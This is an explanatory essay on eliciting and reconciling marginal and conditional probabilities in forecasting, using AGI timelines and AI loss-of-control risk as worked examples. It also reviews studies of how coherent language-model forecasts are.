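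A forecast can call its probabilities conditional without fully accounting for how the steps depend on each other. Steps three and five, running costs and chip production, both depend on how much computation AGI needs. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it needs little. If it does, the chance of low running costs is 70% and the chance of enough chips is 80%. If it needs a lot, those chances are 2.5% and 10%. The overall chance of low running costs is then 16%, as in the paper, and the overall chance of enough chips is 24%.

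But if running costs turn out to be low, the chance that AGI needs little computation jumps from 20% to 87.5%, and the chance of enough chips rises to 71%. A forecaster who considered the condition and raised her estimate for chips from 24% to 46% would think she had corrected generously, but her estimate would still be far too low. These numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made this mistake, but they illustrate how hard it is to avoid, because people don't naturally imagine a world where three difficult things have already gone right.

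### The 2043 forecast in late 2026

The forecast still has 16 years to go, but it already looks much too low. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and from models based on computing power are now in the 2030s. The latest large survey of experts they cite has a median of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", 13 years earlier than the median in the previous year's survey. A median of 2047 normally means a somewhat less than 50% chance by 2043, which is hard to reconcile with 0.4%.

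The best opposing evidence is that deployment takes longer than invention. The same survey gives a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, although that date has also moved earlier, by 48 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set demanding criteria, including cheap robots and huge numbers of chips, and said in 2023 that they expected stunning progress that would not meet them.

Conditional probabilities can show how much that high bar would have to lower the forecast. The November forecasts of Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance before 2028 if nobody slows down. Suppose a more cautious forecaster lowers this to 20% to allow for a slowdown and for the group's overconfidence. If the total probability of transformative AGI by 2043 is only 0.4%, its probability given TED-AI before 2028 can be at most 0.4 / 20 = 2%. With the group's own range, the limit would be about 0.6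 to 1.1%.

So the forecast implies that AIs (TED-AI) matching the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including chip design and robotics, would have at least a 98% chance of failing to make themselves cheap and build enough robots within 15 years. A war or a lasting ban could stop them, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 38% chance of avoiding every kind of derailment on their list, so the technical steps would have at most about a 5% chance of success. An estimate that low is very hard to defend for a world that already has TED-AI, even if it might have seemed cautious in 2023.

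## Eliciting both probabilities and reconciling them

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had both an intuitive estimate and a product of ten conditional probabilities for the same question, and they kept the product. Anyone who asks forecasters for both marginal and conditional probabilities will often face this choice. Suppose a forecaster gives a slowdown in AI development a 30% chance. She puts the risk of losing control of AI at 5% with a slowdown and 20% without one, and separately estimates the overall risk at 10%. Her first three numbers imply an overall risk of 0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 20% = 15.5%. She has to change at least one of the four numbers to make them consistent, but the arithmetic doesn't determine which.

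### Which kind is easier to judge

The argument for trusting the conditional probabilities is that they are easier to estimate. *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) explains that stating a marginal probability requires averaging over everything the question leaves open. To arrive at 10%, the forecaster must imagine worlds with and without a slowdown, judge the risk in each, and weight those risks by how likely each world is, all in her head. She can arrive at 5% by thinking about only one kind of world.

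A conditional question also leaves a lot open, and the condition helps only to the extent that it settles things that affect the answer. For example, "if there is a slowdown" doesn't specify who agreed to it, how long it lasts or what frightened people into it, so the forecaster still has to average over those possibilities.

The number of conditional questions also grows quickly. With n events, there are n² − n questions of the form "If this happens, how likely is that?" Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, notes that most studies use 10 to 40 events, which means 90 to 1,560 questions. Most experts will give less thought to the later questions when there are over a thousand.

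People's answers also depend on how the questioner divides up the possibilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) summarises psychological research in which people's probabilities for a hypothesis and its opposite add up to about 1, but those for three or more exhaustive hypotheses add up to more than 1. Describing a hypothesis as a list of its parts also makes it seem more likely. Suppose the forecaster who gave "a slowdown" 30% is instead asked about a slowdown through a treaty, through domestic regulation and through a chip shortage, and answers 15%, 12% and 10%. With the 70% for no slowdown, her total is now 107%. Rescaling it to 100% leaves slowdowns at 34.6%, which is higher than her original 30% only because the questioner split one branch into three.

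This bias can counteract the multiple-stage fallacy, because listing many separate routes to an outcome tends to make it look probable. A tree's designer can therefore influence the result without suggesting any probabilities.

Forecasters can also neglect the condition, which is part of Yudkowsky's complaint about chains. Or they can misread it, as when some respondents take "if A happens" to mean "if A happens first". The chance of a slowdown after an AI accident could be high, while the chance of a slowdown by 2030 given an accident by 2030 is lower, because some accidents will happen too late to cause a slowdown by then. If a question doesn't specify the order, some respondents will estimate the first probability and others the second.

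### Cross-impact analysis

Forecasters have been trying to combine marginal and conditional probabilities since 1966, when Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed a game called *Future* for Kaiser Aluminum. Each card described a future event and its probability. A player rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, the player turned the card over and found instructions for changing the probabilities of other events, such as raising that of event 12 by 10% and lowering that of event 53 by 15%. Players could also "invest" in an event they wanted, and sometimes the best way to get it was to invest in a different event that made it more likely.

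In 1968, Gordon and Hayward turned the game into a computer program at UCLA. The program played the game many times, and the frequency of each event became its revised probability. This was the start of cross-impact analysis, a family of methods based on experts' judgements of how events affect one another.

The early versions were unclear about what the probability on the front of a card meant. Suppose event A has a 40% chance, event B has a 30% chance, and A would raise the chance of B to 50%. If the 30% is the chance of B without A, the overall chance of B is 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 38%, and the program's revision is correct. But if the expert had already allowed for A when she said 30%, the revision counts A twice. The chance of B without A must then be (0.30 − 0.40 × 0.50) / 0.60 = 16.7%. Gordon says that some studies used the first reading and others the second, which he calls more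 elegant. Only under the second reading is the number on the card a marginal probability in the usual sense, and can a contradiction reveal a mistake.

Norman Dalkey brought in the laws of probability in 1971. Roponen and Salo describe his method as computing a feasible set of scenario probabilities, provided that the experts' matrix of judgements is consistent. To be consistent, the matrix has to meet at least two conditions. Each conditional probability must lie within the Fréchet bounds, the range that the marginals allow. The two conditionals for a pair of events must also imply the same chance of both happening:

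P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A).

The second condition is much easier to break. Gordon's illustration of the method has four events and twelve conditional probabilities, all within their bounds. Event 1 has a 25% chance and event 2 has a 40% chance. Event 2 has a 50% chance if event 1 happens, so the chance of both is 0.25 × 0.50 = 12.5%. But event 1 has a 60% chance if event 2 happens, which makes the chance of both 0.40 × 0.60 = 24%. The other five pairs are also inconsistent. Each number could still be a sensible answer to "What if this event happens first?", but then the numbers aren't ordinary conditional probabilities and these rules don't apply.

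Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, concluded that such problems ruled out cross-impact analysis in its existing form as a quantitative technique. They still recommended it for prompting discussion, and thought some of the results could be a rough guide. Their caution was reasonable, because the conclusions can depend on how an analyst removes contradictions between the probabilities. *Cross-impact analysis experimentation using two techniques to revise marginal probabilities* (2011) compared a simulation with a difference equation and found that the choice between them could change which events ranked as most important.

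Some later methods avoid the problem by leaving out probabilities, as the cross-impact balances behind Schweizer and colleagues' population scenarios originally did. These methods are easier to use, but they can't be used to calculate an expected loss.

### Fitting a distribution to conflicting judgements

Roponen and Salo keep the probabilities and accept that experts will contradict themselves. They ask for the marginal probability of each outcome, then for a multiplier for each pair of outcomes:

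C(a, b) = P(a | b) / P(a).

A multiplier of 2 means that a is twice as likely given b as it is overall, and a multiplier of 1 means that b makes no difference to the probability of a. They cite evidence that people are better at judging relative sizes than at giving numerical values. The multiplier is the same in both directions, because P(a | b) / P(a) and P(b | a) / P(b) both equal P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)). This halves the number of questions. It also means that a multiplier need not describe a cause. For example, a smoke alarm and a heat alarm in the same building have a multiplier well above 1, though neither sets off the other.

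The symmetry is a quick way to find contradictions. The forecaster who puts the overall risk of losing control at 10% puts it at 20% if there is no slowdown, which is twice as high. By symmetry, the probability that there was no slowdown must also double if control is lost, from 70% to 140%, which is impossible.

Most contradictions are harder to see. Roponen and Salo invent an island whose electricity supply depends on nuclear power, renewables and storage. They fill in multipliers that look reasonable, and the joint probabilities for nuclear power and renewables add up to 1.014. To handle such cases, they look for the joint distribution q that comes closest to the experts' answers, by minimising

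Σ [q(a and b) − C(a, b) × P(a) × P(b)]²

over all the pairs the experts judged. The probabilities in q can't be negative, and they must reproduce every stated marginal exactly. The computer adds one factor at a time, finding the best conditional probabilities for the new factor given the combinations it has already built. Experts can also declare two factors irrelevant to each other once a third is known, which removes questions and makes each step smaller.

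When experts' answers conflict, this method always changes the conditional probabilities and never the marginals. If conditionals were really easier to judge, one would do the opposite. The method can also give strange results. In the slowdown example, the stated conditionals imply probabilities of 1.5% for "slowdown and loss of control" and 14% for "no slowdown and loss of control", but the stated marginal for loss of control is only 10%. Least squares would subtract half of the 5.5-point excess from each, but the first probability can't go below zero. It therefore falls to zero, and the second falls to 10%. The forecaster gave a 5% risk of loss of control after a slowdown, but the fitted distribution has no risk after a slowdown and a 14.3% risk without one.

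Roponen and Salo also compute which multipliers the fit changed most so that experts can revise them, a step that is essential in this example.

Even consistent answers rarely determine a single distribution, because there are far fewer pairs than scenarios. Roponen and Salo's solver starts from equal probabilities and tends to stay close to them where the experts have said nothing. The order in which the computer adds the factors also affects the result, though only slightly in their tests. They drew ten random distributions over 6,561 scenarios and calculated consistent inputs from each. Changing the order shifted the fitted probabilities by between 0.013 and 0.027 in total across all the scenarios.

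### 3D printing in the Finnish army

Roponen and Salo used the method to study what 3D printing might mean for the Finnish Defence Forces by 2035. They began with ten uncertain factors, such as the growth of the industry and the number of graduates with relevant skills. Experts from the military and the research community discussed the factors in a four-hour video workshop and split one factor into two, printing speed and printing cost. Eleven factors with three outcomes each give 3¹¹ = 177,147 scenarios but at most 495 multipliers. The experts judged only the pairs of factors they thought were informative about each other.

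To save time, the experts scored each pair of outcomes from −3 to 3, which stood for multipliers from 1/3 to 3. Some answers were impossible. For instance, the scores implied that stable growth in the global industry would make some level of printing costs more likely without making any level less likely. The fit took 3.9 seconds on a laptop and gave a probability for every scenario.

One result was a 41% chance that printed spare parts would have little importance both in peacetime and in a crisis. The experts had already given a 70% chance of low importance in peacetime and 45% in a crisis, and the method reproduces those figures by construction. Those two figures are consistent with any joint probability from 15% to 45%, so the 41% adds information. It implies that if printed parts have little importance in a crisis, there is about a 91% chance that they also have little importance in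 peacetime.

The fitted model also gave printed parts almost no chance of an important role if the army had access to only a few digital model files. Roponen and Salo infer that the army should start building a library of files soon if it wants to print parts. This inference is sensible because collecting files takes years, but it relies on knowledge about procurement as well as the probabilities. The case study also doesn't test accuracy, since nobody will know until 2035 how the army uses 3D printing, and even then the result will be a single scenario out of 177,147.

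### Which conditional questions to ask

Nobody can ask every conditional question, so it helps to know which ones matter. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for those that matter to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which they define as fewer than 5,000 people surviving at some point before then. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking each for events that would greatly change their estimate of the extinction risk, and turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then estimated the probability of each event and the probability of extinction if it did or didn't happen.

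The events had to be plausible, meaning at least 10% likely, but this probability could be conditional on an earlier event in the tree. For example, an event with a 10% chance given an earlier event that itself has a 10% chance qualifies, even though the chance of both happening is only 1%.

The study ranks questions by their "value of information", which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her mind. One version of this measure is the mutual information between the two events, which is zero if they are independent. For a final outcome U and an earlier event C, it is

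I(U; C) = Σ P(u and c) × log₂ [P(u and c) / (P(u) × P(c))],

where the sum runs over the four combinations of U and C happening or not.

Once the slowdown forecaster has corrected her overall risk to 15.5%, learning whether there will be a slowdown would reduce her uncertainty about loss of control by 0.031 bits on average, or about 5%. Learning whether an event with a 1% chance of happening will occur would reduce it by only about 0.0075 bits, a quarter as much, even if the event would raise the risk to 60%. A high conditional probability is therefore not enough to make a question valuable when the event is unlikely.

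McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two platforms. The scores are percentages of the maximum possible value:

| Question | Source | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes or movement | Interviews | 3.55% |
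| Deep learning revenue | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success of "superalignment" | Platforms | 0.28% |
| A long-standing bet on the Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 questions from the interviews were more informative than every platform question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among those that resolve later, they were on average eleven times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant.

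With eight forecasters, the ninefold figure is very uncertain. The comparison also favours the interviews, because the interviewers were looking for events that would change people's minds about extinction, while people often choose platform questions because they are interesting in themselves. Still, those questions were some of the most popular on AI, and these forecasters would have learned almost nothing about extinction from the answers. The scores measure how much people *expect* to update, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether the forecasters actually update as expected.

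One of the study's conditional estimates also shows how much the wording of a "warning shot" matters. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if, by 2030, AI systems had done something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this surprising, because such a warning could also frighten governments into acting. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had forecast each event. In another of their studies, with many of the same people, the warning shot was an AI killing large numbers of people or causing enormous damage, and the concerned participants thought it would lower the risk.

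### Contradictions as information

Molly Hickman, who worked on that study, thinks the contradictions are useful. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (2025), she describes an expert who gives an event a 10% chance without having thought about it much. The expert then estimates the probability of a related event, and how likely the first event would be if the related one did or didn't happen. These answers imply a 13% chance of the first event. Hickman doesn't give the inputs, but a 20% chance of the related event, with probabilities for the first event of 45% if the related one happens and 5% if it doesn't, would produce that result.

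Hickman thinks experts learn something by answering the questions. Domain experts know more than professional forecasters but are often worse at turning what they know into numbers, just as farmers don't seem to be better than traders at trading crop futures. Conditional questions draw out more of that knowledge. Hickman therefore doesn't force an expert's answers to agree when she calculates the value of a question. If thinking about a related event changed the expert's mind, she takes that as a sign that the event is informative.

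That is partly right, but Hickman's formula combines two different things. With the slowdown forecaster's original 10%, it gives the slowdown question a value of 0.052 bits. Of this, 0.031 bits is what she would gain by learning whether a slowdown happens. The other 0.021 bits comes from the gap between her original 10% and the 15.5% implied by her conditional forecasts. An event with no bearing on the outcome can therefore get a positive score. If the expert first says 10%, then says 13% whether or not the event happens, the formula gives the question about 0.007 bits, even though learning the answer wouldn't change her forecast. It would be better to report the two parts separately, since the first identifies events worth watching and the second identifies forecasts that the expert hadn't thought through.

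Hickman also suggests that two people who disagree should try forecasting on each other's trees, since they may be using different basic concepts. One might think of "institutional competence" as a single factor that determines how several crises turn out, while the other treats each crisis separately. Using only one tree would hide that disagreement.

### Repairing one forecast

Hickman's approach finds the contradiction, but the slowdown forecaster still needs four numbers that agree. These are some of the ways to get them:

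| Repair | Chance of slowdown | Risk with slowdown | Risk without slowdown | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (as stated) | 30% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Change the overall risk | 30% | 5% | 20% | 15.5% |
| Change the chance of a slowdown | 66.7% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Change the risk without a slowdown | 30% | 5% | 12.1% | 10% |
| Scale down both conditional risks | 30% | 3.2% | 12.9% | 10% |
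| Least squares, keeping both marginals | 30% | 0% | 14.3% | 10% |
| Average the two overall risks, then scale | 30% | 4.1% | 16.5% | 12.8% |

She can't fix the problem by changing only the risk with a slowdown, because it would have to be −13.3%.

If the conditional risks are also causal, a slowdown lowers the risk by 15 points under the first two repairs but by only 7 under the third. The choice of repair could therefore change whether a government finds a slowdown worthwhile.

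If she didn't fix the contradiction, a trader could take her money. He buys a contract from her for 10 cents that pays $1 if control is lost. He then sells her two more with the same payout, one for 5 cents that counts only if there is a slowdown and one for 20 cents that counts only if there isn't. He refunds whichever one doesn't count. The payouts for loss of control cancel out, so he loses 5 cents if there is a slowdown and gains 10 cents if there isn't. To even this out, he pays her 4.5 cents for a contract that pays 15 cents if there is a slowdown, which is a fair price given her 30% probability of one. Now he makes 5.5 cents whatever happens, matching the 5.5-point gap between her two estimates of the overall risk. Philosophers and economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

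Every repair in the table stops the trader, even the one in which slowdowns are perfectly safe, so coherence is a weak requirement. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) points out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. It also reports a more encouraging result from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024): any incoherent set of forecasts can be changed in a way that improves them on average, whatever happens, though this result doesn't show which of her beliefs is wrong.

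How she should fix the inconsistency depends on where each number came from. If the 10% was a first impression and she worked out the others carefully, she should change the 10%. If the 10% came from a careful reading of other people's forecasts and the 20% was a guess, she should change the 20%. Averaging the two overall figures makes sense if she has compared her reasons for them and found them equally good.

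She may also find that the problem is in the scenarios. Perhaps she was thinking of an all-out race when she said 20%, but "no slowdown" also includes worlds where AI progress stalls on its own. Suppose she gives a race 50% and a stall 20%, and puts the risk after a stall at 1%. The overall risk is then 0.30 × 5% + 0.50 × 20% + 0.20 × 1% = 11.7%, which removes most of the contradiction. She couldn't have found this through any of the mechanical repairs, because the stall scenario wasn't among their inputs.

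### Coherence of language-model forecasts

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times without it remembering its earlier answers, which is impossible with people. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, did this with seven leading models. Each problem included a short set of records, such as the past reporting of a news source that might be careful or careless. In separate conversations, the model estimated the probability of a claim, the probability that the source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careful and if it was careless. Potash then compared the direct estimate of the claim's probability with the one implied by the other estimates.

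He measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). On this scale, the slowdown forecaster's 10% and 15.5% are 0.50 apart. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged a gap of 0.08 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.12, both less than 2 percentage points. The least coherent model, Claude Haiku 5.5, averaged 0.37. When a problem stated every probability and had no linked sub-claims, every model's average gap was 0.055 or less. The gaps grew when the models had to turn phrases such as "most sources are careful" into numbers, and especially when a claim depended on several linked sub-claims. Longer reasoning didn't make the answers more coherent.

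Potash also reworded the questions to separate unstable answers from lasting contradictions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 both had an average gap of 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the problem. Gemini's gaps often persisted, so asking again wouldn't help. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, had lasting contradictions even on problems that stated every probability. Interviewers could try the same test on people, preferably asking the reworded questions some weeks later so that people don't just remember their first answers.

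Because every problem had a correct answer, Potash could check which of two conflicting answers was better. For Gemini, the answer built from conditional probabilities was closer to the truth in 64% of the cases with large gaps. For Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error. DeepSeek's mistakes were mainly in the probabilities of the conditions, such as whether the source was careful, and less in the probabilities given those conditions. So even among language models, neither conditionals nor marginals are more accurate as a general rule. Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. However, these were constructed puzzles that included all the relevant evidence.

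Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on real forecasts of next-day stock returns, using 100 combinations of a stock and a date. They measured incoherence by the profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked, which ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models were also generally more accurate, but accuracy varied much less.

GPT-OSS-120B's answers became more incoherent when Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks or two days together. These questions were about joint probabilities, not conditional ones, but the result is still a concern for anyone who wants a model to fill in a scenario tree. Some irrelevant remarks, such as a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70%, also made the answers less coherent.

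More capable models may do better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found, across five model families, that larger and more capable models updated their probabilities on new evidence more consistently with Bayes' rule. Andrews and Sarkar almost eliminated the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B's answers without changing the model, by asking all 14 questions about a stock's next-day return in one query instead of separately.

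The same remedy would probably help a human forecaster, who could see all four of her numbers on one page and adjust them until they agreed. But she would then lose the check that separate answers provide, since a disagreement between them can reveal a mistake. An interviewer should therefore ask for the overall risk first, ask for the parts later without showing her the first answer, and put them side by side only after recording both.
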